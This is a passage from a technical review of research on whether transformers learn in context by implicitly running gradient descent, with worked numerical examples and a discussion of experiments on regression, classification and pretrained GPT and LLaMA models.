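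Least squares matched the network best, with an average squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Prompts with fewer than eight examples were the most informative, because many sets of weights then fit the examples perfectly. The network's predictions matched those from the smallest of these sets, as least squares predictions do. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the best match was ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty for that amount of noise.

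The best match also changed with the network's depth. A one-layer network was closest to a single gradient step, though even that fit was not good. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. This fits the idea that shallow networks have too few layers to finish a longer computation, but it doesn't show that the deep networks run more of the same algorithm.

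To look for intermediate results, Akyürek and colleagues used probes, small auxiliary networks trained to recover a given quantity from another network's activations. For inputs with four numbers, the probes could recover the sum of $y_i x_i$ over the examples around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12. As a control, they probed a network trained on a single fixed function, which could make predictions without learning anything from its prompt. The probes were much worse at recovering the sum from this network.

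A network that calculates the weights from the sum would produce the two in this order. But both gradient descent starting from zero and the exact least-squares formula need the sum, so the order can't distinguish between the two methods. A probe also shows only that the activations contain a quantity, not that later layers use it. The researchers called this evidence preliminary.

MIT's news office was less cautious in *Solving a machine-learning mystery*, where Zewe (2023) introduced the work as showing how models like GPT-3 learn a task from a few examples. Akyürek told Zewe that small models inside large ones could explain almost all the learning that researchers had seen in large models. The experiments didn't test this, because the network had trained only on regression prompts.

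### One attention layer as one gradient step

Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer with suitable weights can perform a gradient step on one example in a fixed number of layers. In December 2022, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed with a simpler construction that one layer of linear self-attention, which leaves out the softmax, can perform a gradient step on all the examples at once.

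Suppose the model to be fitted predicts $y$ as $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a list of weights, and the prompt contains $N$ examples. The in-context loss is the model's error on those examples:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ by:

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - w\cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

If $w$ starts at zero, the term $w\cdot x_i$ disappears. The new weights are $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for a new input $x$ is:

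$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

A linear self-attention layer computes this prediction exactly if the keys are the $x_i$, the values are the $y_i$, the query is $x$, and the layer multiplies its output by $\eta/N$. Its trained weights only have to select the right part of each token and supply the learning rate. In this construction, Branwen's "fast weights" are the $w$ of a regression model after one gradient step.

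The next step is harder because $w$ is no longer zero, so the gradient depends on how much of each $y_i$ the model still gets wrong. Von Oswald and colleagues handle this by changing the data instead of the model. The error after a step can be written in two ways:

$$(w+\Delta w)\cdot x_i - y_i \;=\; w\cdot x_i - (y_i - \Delta w\cdot x_i)$$

The left side changes the weights, while the right side keeps them the same and reduces the target by the amount that the step explained. A layer can therefore subtract $\Delta w\cdot x_i$ from every target and pass on the remainders, so that the next layer can use the same formula, again starting from zero weights. The attention operation that makes the prediction for the new input also calculates these subtractions, since each example can serve as a query too. The slot for the unknown $y$ starts at zero and accumulates the prediction with a minus sign,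 which the network reverses at the end. If the model starts from nonzero weights $w_0$, the values in the first layer are the errors $y_i - w_0\cdot x_i$, and the slot starts at $-w_0\cdot x$.

A forward pass that works like this performs in-context gradient descent, even if the fitted $w$ never appears as an explicit list of numbers.

### A worked example

Take a prompt with the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2), followed by $x = 3$. The hidden rule doubles the input, so the correct answer is 6. Let the learning rate be 0.25.

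The first layer multiplies the query 3 by the keys 1, 2 and −1 to get match strengths of 3, 6 and −3. Multiplying these by the values 2, 4 and −2 gives 6, 24 and 6, which add up to 36. The layer multiplies the total by 0.25/3 and gets 3, which is what a line with a slope of 1 predicts for the query. The layer also subtracts that line's predictions for the three keys, 1, 2 and −1, from the targets 2, 4 and −2. This leaves 1, 2 and −1 as the targets for the next layer.

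| Layer | Targets at the start | Fitted slope afterwards | Prediction for 3 | In-context loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, −2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, −1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 | 0.0625 |

Each layer halves the remaining error in the prediction and cuts the in-context loss to a quarter of its previous value, starting from a loss of 4 before the first layer. A network with three such layers would predict 5.25.

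The construction assumes that each token contains both an $x$ and its $y$. In an ordinary prompt they are separate tokens, so an earlier layer has to combine them. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one attention layer can copy each $y$ next to its $x$, then trained a two-layer network on separate tokens. Its loss matched that of one gradient step rather than two, and its first layer started to combine neighboring tokens shortly before the loss fell. This combining resembles the copying that Olsson and colleagues found in the first half of an induction head. The experiment only worked with softmax in the first layer.

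### Trained networks and the construction

To find out what training produces, rather than what hand-chosen weights make possible, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear self-attention layer from random initial weights on prompts with ten examples, each with ten input numbers. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent at the learning rate that worked best across 10,000 training prompts.

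The two had the same loss and nearly the same predictions on new prompts. The researchers also measured how sensitive each prediction was to small changes in the new input, and the sensitivities agreed almost perfectly. For a linear model, these sensitivities are the fitted weights, so comparing them shows whether two methods have fitted the same model to a prompt.

Two different algorithms could still pass these tests, so the researchers also compared the trained weights with those of the construction. After rescaling that didn't change the output, the two sets of weights looked alike, and a network with weights halfway between them performed just as well. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training. The researchers then applied the trained layer 50 times in a row, although it had been trained to be used only once. With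 a smaller step size, its error kept falling along with that of repeated gradient descent.

The layer matched gradient descent only when it was trained on enough different functions. It did not align with gradient descent when the researchers reused the same 128 functions throughout training, but it aligned almost perfectly when they used several thousand. Raventós and colleagues later found a similar dependence on the number of training functions.

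### GD++ in deeper networks

Deeper networks did better than gradient descent with one step per layer, so plain gradient descent could not fully describe them. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they called GD++ matched the networks much better.

GD++ deals with a weakness of ordinary gradient descent. In the worked example, a learning rate of 0.5 would have produced the correct slope in one step. With several inputs, though, one learning rate rarely suits them all. If the inputs vary much more in one direction than in another, a rate small enough to be stable in the first direction makes slow progress in the second. GD++ reduces the imbalance by also changing the inputs at each layer:

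$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \gamma \sum_i x_i\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a small number that training can tune. The change multiplies a curvature of $\lambda$ by $(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. If the loss has a curvature of 5 in one direction and 1 in another, setting $\gamma = 0.1$ changes them to 1.25 and 0.81, which reduces their ratio from 5 to about 1.5. The next gradient step can then make good progress in both directions. An attention layer can change the inputs in this way while it updates the targets.

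A two-layer network that used the same weights in both layers closely matched GD++, and its weights matched a construction for GD++. For a five-layer network with separate weights in each layer, the researchers had to tune ten numbers, a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each step of GD++. The network's predictions and sensitivities then agreed almost perfectly with those of GD++. But averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones made the five-layer network worse, at least with the simple scale correction that had worked before. The evidence for this network therefore comes only from its behavior, without the support from weights that the single-layer result had.

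To fit a curve, a transformer can use the small network in each block that processes each position separately. This network can turn an input into a set of features, and attention can then fit a linear model to those features. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves of varying height and phase, with ten points per prompt. The trained transformer predicted nearly the same curves as a separate network whose last layer they updated by one gradient step.

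### Why softmax weakens the match

The agreement was worse with the ordinary softmax attention that GPT-3 uses. Softmax turns matches into positive proportions, but the construction needs negative values, such as the −3 in the worked example. For small matches, softmax also adds an unwanted constant, because $e^z$ is roughly $1+z$.

A layer with two attention heads can partly correct this by subtracting one head's output from the other's, which cancels the constant. Von Oswald and colleagues saw this pattern in the weights of a trained two-head layer. That layer came much closer to gradient descent than a one-head layer did, but still had a higher loss. Layer normalization, a rescaling step that GPT-3 also uses, also worsened performance and alignment with gradient descent. The researchers speculated that these shortcomings would hardly matter in large, deep transformers, but had no direct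 evidence for this.

They nevertheless proposed that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, though they expected their results to explain only a limited part of a complex process. They also called their trained transformers mesa-optimizers, which raises a separate question about goals. A critical post on the Alignment Forum, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, objected that the original summary promised an understanding of "optimized Transformers that learn in-context". That phrase describes GPT, but the work studied small models, usually with one layer, trained on toy problems. Researchers later tested models trained on text.

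### Expressing, learning and identifying an algorithm

People often conflate three claims about these networks: that a transformer can implement gradient descent, that training leads it to do so, and that gradient descent correctly describes what a trained network does. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The constructions show that transformers can express gradient descent, but they give little reason to favor it over other algorithms. Akyürek and colleagues also constructed a transformer that solves ridge regression exactly, processing one example at a time. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that transformers with linear attention can approximate more powerful methods, including for logistic regression, which predicts a category instead of a number.

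Theorists have explained fairly well why training finds gradient descent in a single layer. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2024) proves that one gradient step is the best that one layer of linear self-attention can do on such problems. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that training reaches the best solution.

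In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) showed that when inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best single layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix to compensate for the imbalance. Training stores this matrix in the layer's weights, so it reflects how the training inputs typically vary and is the same for every prompt. If the training prompts contain few examples, the matrix also makes smaller corrections, which limits the damage from unrepresentative data. The learned procedure is therefore partly specialized to its training data, even though it can fit functions that never appeared there.

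For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues proved only that the training loss has critical points, where its slope is zero, at which each layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, one such point corresponds to GD++. A critical point may not be the best solution, and training may not end there. But when they trained three-layer networks, the weights approached the predicted form and the loss fell almost to zero.

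*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) went further for looped transformers, which apply one layer repeatedly. It proved that the best such network performs several steps of preconditioned gradient descent. It also proved that, for inputs that vary equally in all directions, an idealized form of training comes close to that solution. The proof fixes many of the layer's weights at zero in advance, and GPT-3 has separate weights for each of its 96 layers, so the result doesn't carry over to GPT-3.

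More training experiments can't remove one objection to the claim about mechanism. One gradient step on a linear model, starting from zero, is such a simple formula that other descriptions fit it equally well. Garg and colleagues had used the average of $y_i x_i$, which is one gradient step with a learning rate of 1, as a simple baseline that crudely estimates the weights. They didn't call it gradient descent. One could also describe the formula as a memory that stores each $y_i$ under the key $x_i$, or as kernel smoothing, in which each example contributes to the prediction according to its similarity to the new input.

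Von Oswald and colleagues accepted the equivalence with kernel smoothing in an appendix. They replied that it comes from looking at a single layer, since deeper networks can reduce the error over several steps. This is a good reply, because the second layer in the worked example works on what the first left unexplained, which a single round of smoothing doesn't do. For one layer, we can read the calculation from the weights, so calling it gradient descent adds little. If several layers are performing gradient descent, each should correct the errors left by the one before, which can be tested.

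Output comparisons can be ambiguous even then. Two steps in the worked example gave a slope of 1.5. Ridge regression with a penalty of 2 gives the same slope, because it divides the sum of $y_i x_i$ by the sum of the squared inputs plus the penalty, and $12/(6 + 2) = 1.5$. An unfinished run of gradient descent can thus produce the same output as ridge regression. The networks with two to four layers that Akyürek and colleagues found closest to ridge regression might have been taking a few gradient steps, and their outputs on those prompts don't show which method they used.

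### Faster algorithms in deeper networks

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that deeper transformers use a method that converges faster than gradient descent. They trained a 12-layer network with ordinary softmax attention on inputs of 20 numbers, using the same set-up as Garg and colleagues. They then froze the network and trained a new output layer for each depth, so that they could compare the predictions after successive layers with the steps of known algorithms.

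The closest match was Iterative Newton, which improves an estimate of the inverse of a matrix. The matrix, $S$, is the sum of $x_i x_i^T$ over the examples, and its inverse turns the sum of $y_i x_i$ into the least-squares weights. Each iteration replaces the estimate $M$ with:

$$M_{\text{new}} = 2M - MSM$$

In the worked example $S$ is just the number 6, so $M$ should approach 1/6. Starting both methods from a prediction of 3 gives:

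| Prediction | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 |
| After one more step | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| After two more steps | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| After three more steps | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Gradient descent halves the error at each step, while iterative Newton squares the fraction of the error that remains, so a half becomes a quarter, then a sixteenth, then 1/256. Iterative Newton is a second-order method, meaning it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

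Between layers 3 and 9, each layer of the transformer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match the later layers, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of its steps. The difference was greatest when the inputs varied 100 times as much in half of the directions as in the others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, while the 12-layer transformer still matched 21 iterations of Newton's method. The directions with more variation changed from prompt to prompt, so a fixed correction of the kind Ahn and colleagues studied could not have solved the problem.

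Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can carry out $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers. But they didn't claim that their network uses Newton's method, because its progress also resembled that of BFGS, another method that uses curvature. The speed of improvement therefore only narrows the choice to a family of algorithms. They also trained a recurrent network on the same task. Its predictions did not improve from layer to layer and fitted recent examples better than early ones, which is closer to gradient descent that handles examples one at a time. Different architectures can therefore learn different procedures from the same training task.

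The disagreement with the earlier work is smaller than it looks. Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, proved that GD++ is a second-order method. It changes the inputs according to the examples in each prompt, so repeated steps act much like an estimate of the inverse matrix. Fu and colleagues cited this result as support for their claim. In both accounts, the layers can improve a fit step by step, but plain gradient descent does not describe the deeper networks.

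### Softmax attention and classification

Predicting a number is still very different from predicting a token, which is a choice among categories. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh studied classification with one layer of ordinary softmax attention in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025). Each prompt contained points on a sphere, usually 100 points with five coordinates each. Every prompt also had five new hidden reference points, one for each class, and each point belonged to the class of its nearest reference point.

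They found that the layer can perform one step of kernel gradient descent. A kernel is a measure of similarity, in this case one that falls off with distance, and kernel gradient descent fits a model that adds up such similarities instead of a straight line. The scores for the five classes are:

$$c\sum_i a_i\,y_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(x_i\cdot x/\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j\cdot x/\sigma^2)}$$

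Each $y_i$ is a list with a 1 for the example's class and zeros elsewhere. $\sigma$ sets how close an example must be to the new input to count, and $c$ controls how confident the prediction is. The proportions $a_i$ are ordinary softmax attention weights. In this account, dividing by the sum adapts the learning rate to the prompt, making the steps smaller when many examples lie near the new input. Softmax, which was a source of error in the linear regression experiments, is part of the algorithm here.

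Trained layers closely matched this formula in their losses, confidence and the probabilities they gave to the correct class. They also did better than linear attention, mainly because training could adjust $\sigma$ to the task. The adaptive learning rate helped little when $\sigma$ was fixed at an unsuitable value. With a good $\sigma$ but a fixed learning rate, accuracy was almost as high as the full layer's, but the predictions were less confident.

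The old objection is especially strong here, because the formula is also a vote in which nearby examples count for more. Dragutinović and colleagues describe the more common trained behavior as "selection", in which the layer attends to similar examples and copies their labels. This closely resembles the looser version of an induction head that Olsson and colleagues had proposed. Some of the trained layers did the opposite, attending to the most distant examples and ruling out their labels. Within a single layer, looking up similar cases and fitting a model by gradient descent can be the same calculation, although they had seemed to be rival explanations of GPT-3's few-shot scores.

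## Whether models trained on text do the same, December 2022 onwards

The small transformers of 2022 trained only on regression prompts, whereas GPT-3 trained on ordinary text, most of which isn't a list of examples. A regression prompt also gives a network numbers it can fit a line to. Before a language model could do gradient descent on "house => maison", it would have to turn the words into suitable vectors and have some smaller model to fit to them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, notes that the regression setting "deliberately removes language semantics".

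Some transformer weights can perform gradient descent on a given task, but Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) pointed out in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that this doesn't show that ordinary training on text produces such weights, or that the equivalence holds for every task.

### Rewriting attention as a weight update

In December 2022, the same month in which the one-layer construction appeared, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that GPT models perform gradient descent implicitly. Their argument starts from an ordinary linear layer with weights $W_0$. Training it on inputs $x_i$ adds a matrix to those weights:

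$$\Delta W = \sum_i e_i x_i^T$$

Each $e_i$ is an error signal, which is the gradient at the layer's output multiplied by the negative learning rate. For a new input $x$, the trained layer gives:

$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The sum on the right has the form of linear attention, with the error signals as values, the earlier inputs as keys and $x$ as the query. Dai and colleagues then ran the argument in reverse. They took an attention head from a GPT model, left out the softmax and the scaling, and separated the tokens of the prompt's examples, $x'_i$, from the tokens of the question, $X$:

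$$\Big(W_V X (W_K X)^T + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^T\Big)\,q = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q$$

$W_K$ and $W_V$ are the trained matrices that produce keys and values. The head applies $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ to the query $q$ when the prompt contains no examples, and adding examples has the effect of changing these weights by $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$. Dai and colleagues called the values $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients". They argued that GPT computes these gradients during the forward pass and applies them to itself through attention.

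Branwen's "fast weights" rely on the same rearrangement, and only the name "gradient" is new. In training, $e_i$ depends on how wrong the layer's output was, which is why adding it lowers a loss. Nothing in the second equation makes $W_V x'_i$ an error. Suppose an example has a key of 2 and a value of 5, so that it adds 10 to the temporary weight $w$. One can call this a gradient step on the loss $-10w$, but if the value were −5, one could equally call the change a gradient step on $10w$. In the one-layer construction for regression, however, the keys and values are chosen so that the weight change reduces the error on the examples.

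The Alignment Forum post that criticized the regression work raised this objection too. The identity holds for every linear attention layer, whatever the layer has learned, so it cannot be evidence that GPT learned gradient descent.

### Comparing a prompt with fine-tuning

The case for the claim therefore rests on experiments. Dai and colleagues used two publicly available GPT models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights, and six classification datasets. Four datasets involved classifying text by sentiment or opinion, one by news topic, and one by whether a statement follows from a passage. For each dataset, they gave each model up to 32 examples in a prompt. They also fine-tuned a copy of each model on the same examples and tested it without any in the prompt.

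To make fine-tuning comparable to putting examples in the prompt, the experiments let it change only the matrices that produce keys and values. It took one step per example, in the same order and format as the prompt. Both methods improved on the original model in nearly every case, but examples in the prompt usually helped more. On a set of film reviews, the smaller model's accuracy was 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. On news topics, the figures were 46.3%, 65.3% and 79.2%.

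The researchers then measured how similar the two methods were. The averages across the six datasets were:

| Measure | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fine-tuning corrected and the prompt also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention to the question's own tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
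| Agreement in ranking the example tokens by attention | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

The second and third measures are cosines, which are 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the one-layer regression experiments, the equivalent comparison between the trained layer and gradient descent gave a cosine of almost exactly 1. The values for GPT are far below 1 but clearly above chance.

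High accuracy could explain some of the high percentages in the first row. On the film reviews, the prompted 1.3-billion-parameter model corrected 91.8% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected, but it also answered 92.7% of all questions correctly. A method that is right nearly all the time would overlap heavily with fine-tuning even if it worked quite differently. Accuracy explains the overlap less well on the dataset about whether a statement follows, where the same model corrected 87.5% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected but answered only 57.1% of all questions correctly. However, that dataset had only 56 test questions.

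The Alignment Forum critic suggested that any two changes that improve a model may resemble each other more than either resembles noise, whatever produces them. The critic also complained that several of the properties the paper lists as common to prompting and fine-tuning, such as using the same examples in the same order and affecting only keys and values, were built into the comparison. Defenders can reasonably answer that a fair comparison needed these restrictions and that the similarity scores were not built in. Even so, a comparison with random noise rules out few other explanations.

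Dai and colleagues offered one more piece of support. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which adds a decaying average of past gradients to each step. By analogy, they added a decaying average of past values to each attention layer and trained a model with 350 million weights. It averaged 54.7% accuracy on six few-shot tasks, compared with 51.9% for an ordinary transformer. But as they pointed out, the change also makes attention favor recent tokens, which was already known to help language models. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on values being gradients.

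They acknowledged that real attention, which uses softmax, may work in a more complex way than their simplified version, and that they had not tested larger models or tasks other than classification.

### Similarity in untrained models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion model and found problems in the measures themselves. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to length 1 before calculating how much it changed. This can make unrelated changes look similar. Let $z$ be the original output, and let $r$ and $r'$ be two random changes at right angles to $z$ and to each other, each with a squared length three times that of $z$. The changed outputs $z + r$ and $z + r'$ are then both twice as long as $z$. After rescaling, the two changes point in the directions $r - z$ and $r' -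 z$, and their cosine is:

$$\frac{(r - z)\cdot(r' - z)}{\lVert r - z\rVert\,\lVert r' - z\rVert} = \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert \cdot 2\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Two unrelated changes thus score higher than the GPT models did. Without the rescaling, the average similarity in Deutch and colleagues' own runs fell from 0.187 to 0.102. The attention measure had a different fault. It compared the attention patterns themselves rather than how much each method had changed them. When Deutch and colleagues compared the changes, the average fell from 0.435 to 0.267.

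Their most damaging test used a model with random weights. Such a model cannot learn from its prompt, so any similarity it shows between prompting and fine-tuning cannot come from a learning algorithm that training produced. With the corrected measures, the scores on five datasets were:

| Dataset | Attention output, trained | Attention output, untrained | Attention pattern, trained | Attention pattern, untrained |
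|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (reviews, two labels) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST-5 (reviews, five labels) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR (reviews) | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj (fact or opinion) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB (whether a statement follows) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained model did as well as the trained one on average, which removes most of the support these scores had given Dai and colleagues' claim. Defenders of the claim can still cite the attention patterns, where the trained model scored clearly higher on SST-5 and somewhat higher on two other datasets. Deutch and colleagues summarize their result as untrained models scoring at least as well, which is true for attention outputs but too strong for attention patterns.

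They also identified a reason why a forward pass cannot easily imitate fine-tuning. A prompt's effect on the output of layer 5 can depend only on layers 1 to 5. But when fine-tuning changes the weights of layer 5, the gradient also depends on all the later layers, because it measures how layer 5 affects the final prediction. To imitate this, a forward pass would need information from layer 20 at layer 5, before layer 20 had run.

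Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a version of gradient descent without this problem. It converts each layer's output directly into a next-token prediction, calculates its loss, and updates only that layer. This raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167 and of changes in attention patterns from 0.267 to 0.336. They called the results mixed. The scores were still low, and the method makes much larger updates than ordinary fine-tuning, which might account for some of the gain.

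Deutch and colleagues argued against the strong hypothesis that a prompt has the same effect as gradient descent on the language model itself. The regression work concerns gradient descent on a much smaller model, such as a single line, whose few weights exist only in the activations. The gradient for a line is simple enough for an attention layer to calculate without anything from later layers. Another group had shown that a transformer can train a smaller transformer within its forward pass, but Deutch and colleagues knew of no sign that this happens in real models. Their measures also rely on the assumption that every layer performs gradient descent, so they could miss a model in which only some layers do.

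### Fine-tuning LLaMA on its own prompts

Shen and colleagues tested a larger model, the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA, on four classification datasets. They gave it one to eight examples, either in the prompt or as training data for 200 passes of fine-tuning. They compared the ten most probable next tokens under each method, which reveals differences that accuracy can hide, since two models may both rank "sports" first but share none of the other nine tokens.

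The prompted and fine-tuned models shared fewer of these tokens than two prompts with the same examples in different orders. On news topics, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%, while prompting achieved similar accuracy with far fewer. Shen and colleagues suggested that the prompted model recognizes the task and uses what it has already learned, while fine-tuning on a few examples overfits them.

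Their best-known argument is about the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages the gradients of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. But language models are very sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. Equivalent procedures must respond to reordering in the same way, so in-context learning cannot be equivalent to gradient descent on a batch.

Deutch and colleagues replied that this discrepancy in sensitivity to order is easy to remove by training on the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues had done. For example, suppose a model predicts $y$ as $w$ times $x$, with $w$ starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.25. Training on two conflicting examples, (1, 2) and then (2, 2), moves $w$ to 0.5 and then to 1. The opposite order moves it to 1 and then to 1.25. Shen and colleagues had anticipated this reply by measuring how much LLaMA's output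 probabilities varied across ten orderings of eight examples. They found that prompting was still much more sensitive to order than SGD and Adam, two methods of this kind.

A better defense is that in-context gradient descent in a language model would not treat the examples equally anyway. In GPT-3 and LLaMA, each token receives information only from the tokens before it. If successive layers processed the examples, each layer would use much less data to correct an early example than a late one. The final prediction would then depend on the order of the examples, even though each step resembled a step of batch gradient descent.

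Shen and colleagues also argued that real models' weights differ greatly from the hand-built ones. If LLaMA used the one-layer construction, more than 99.99% of the numbers in its query and key matrices would be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer values near zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the construction's many zeros come from keeping inputs and outputs in separate slots of each token. A network could perform the same calculation with the two mixed together and have hardly any zeros. Shen and colleagues also objected that the construction divides its learning rate by the number of examples, while a fixed weight cannot adjust to the length of the prompt. Softmax partly solves this problem because its proportions shrink as the prompt grows.

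More importantly, the experiments could not rule out gradient descent on a smaller model inside LLaMA. Shen and colleagues looked for it by fine-tuning only the value matrix in one middle or late layer, a guess at where the smaller model might be. But in the regression constructions, the weights that change from prompt to prompt are in the activations, so fine-tuning a stored matrix could fail to match the effect of a prompt even if the smaller model existed. Shen and colleagues acknowledged that searching every possible subset of weights was infeasible, and that a universal equivalence, for any pretrained model and any task, may be too strong a hypothesis. They concluded that the equivalence remained an open question.

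### Small transformers trained to predict sequences

Another way to close the gap was to make the small experiments more like language modeling. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, with no division into examples and questions. Each item was a list of numbers. A hidden matrix $W^*$, chosen at random for each sequence, turned each item into the next, with a little added noise.

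Such a sequence contains its own training examples. If each number is half the previous one, the sequence 8, 4, 2 provides the pairs (8, 4) and (4, 2), from which a model can learn the slope 0.5 and predict 1. In general, the model would have to find the matrix $\Phi$ that minimizes the error on the sequence so far:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

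The networks did this in two stages. The first layer copied each item to the next item's position, so that one position held both halves of a pair. Probes could recover the previous item almost perfectly from that layer's output. When the experimenters hid part of the system's state, the first layer gathered several earlier items, which a predictor needs to make up for the missing information. This copying is the first half of an induction head, and in this account it prepares the data for the optimizer in the later layers.

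A trained network with one layer of linear attention, given pairs already joined in the input, performed one step of gradient descent almost exactly. A two-part algorithm best described deeper networks. The layers gradually correct the current input for the uneven variation in the data, and a single gradient step then gives nearly the least-squares prediction. A network with $k$ layers had almost the same error as $k$ steps of this algorithm, even though the researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the network.

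They found similar results in complete seven-layer transformers with softmax attention. Replacing a softmax layer after the first with a linear one reduced accuracy very little, provided the items contained enough numbers. This counts against the idea that these networks just look up the most similar earlier item, because such a lookup depends on softmax being far from linear. Looking up similar cases also becomes much less accurate as the number of dimensions grows, while fitting a line does not.

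In the test most relevant to GPT-3, the researchers gave the trained networks ordinary regression prompts, which alternate inputs and outputs. The networks had never encountered this format. Their error rose slightly at first, then fell as the number of examples increased. The copying layer caused the initial rise. In the prompt $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$, it joins $x_1$ to $y_1$ and $x_2$ to $y_2$, but it also joins $y_1$ to $x_2$, which are unrelated. A separator token tuned for the purpose reduced the problem. Few-shot learning in these networks was thus a side effect of learning to predict sequences, as Brown and colleagues had supposed it was in GPT-3.

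This answers the objection that in-context optimizers appear only when researchers train directly for few-shot learning, but not the objection about language. Least squares was close to the best possible method for these sequences, and memorization was useless because every sequence had a new matrix. Web text repeats facts and phrases, so a model trained on it can store a great deal in its weights. The evidence for deeper networks is also less direct than for one layer, since it comes from probes and matching errors. Von Oswald and colleagues did find that 16 numbers could describe each attention head in a six-layer linear network as well as its 3,200 weights did, but had difficulty interpreting the resulting formula. They called their system a toy model of mesa-optimization and said the phenomenon needed more study outside controlled experiments.

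### When training finds a gradient step

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved what training does in a still simpler version of this setting, with a single layer of linear attention and sequences without noise. The hidden matrix multiplies each coordinate of an item by its own complex number of size 1, so each coordinate keeps its size throughout the sequence. They also assumed that the layer's weights start in a convenient diagonal form.

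Training leads the layer to perform one gradient step on the errors in the sequence so far, starting from zero, provided the first item meets a certain condition. The condition holds, for example, if the item's coordinates are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. But with normally distributed starting values, this single step gives a prediction that is on average only a fifth of the correct value, even after a very long sequence.

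The reason is that training has to choose one learning rate for all sequences. After a long sequence, the gradient for a coordinate that started at $x$ is proportional to $x^2$, and the learning rate that minimizes the training loss is:

$$\frac{E[x^4]}{E[x^6]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the starting values. The layer therefore predicts $x^2/(5\sigma^2)$ times the correct value. If $\sigma$ is 1, the prediction is a fifth of the correct value for a coordinate that started at 1, and 1.8 times the correct value for one that started at 3. The factor averages a fifth, since $x^2$ averages $\sigma^2$. The method does work if every sequence starts with a single nonzero coordinate of a fixed size, because one learning rate then works for all of them.

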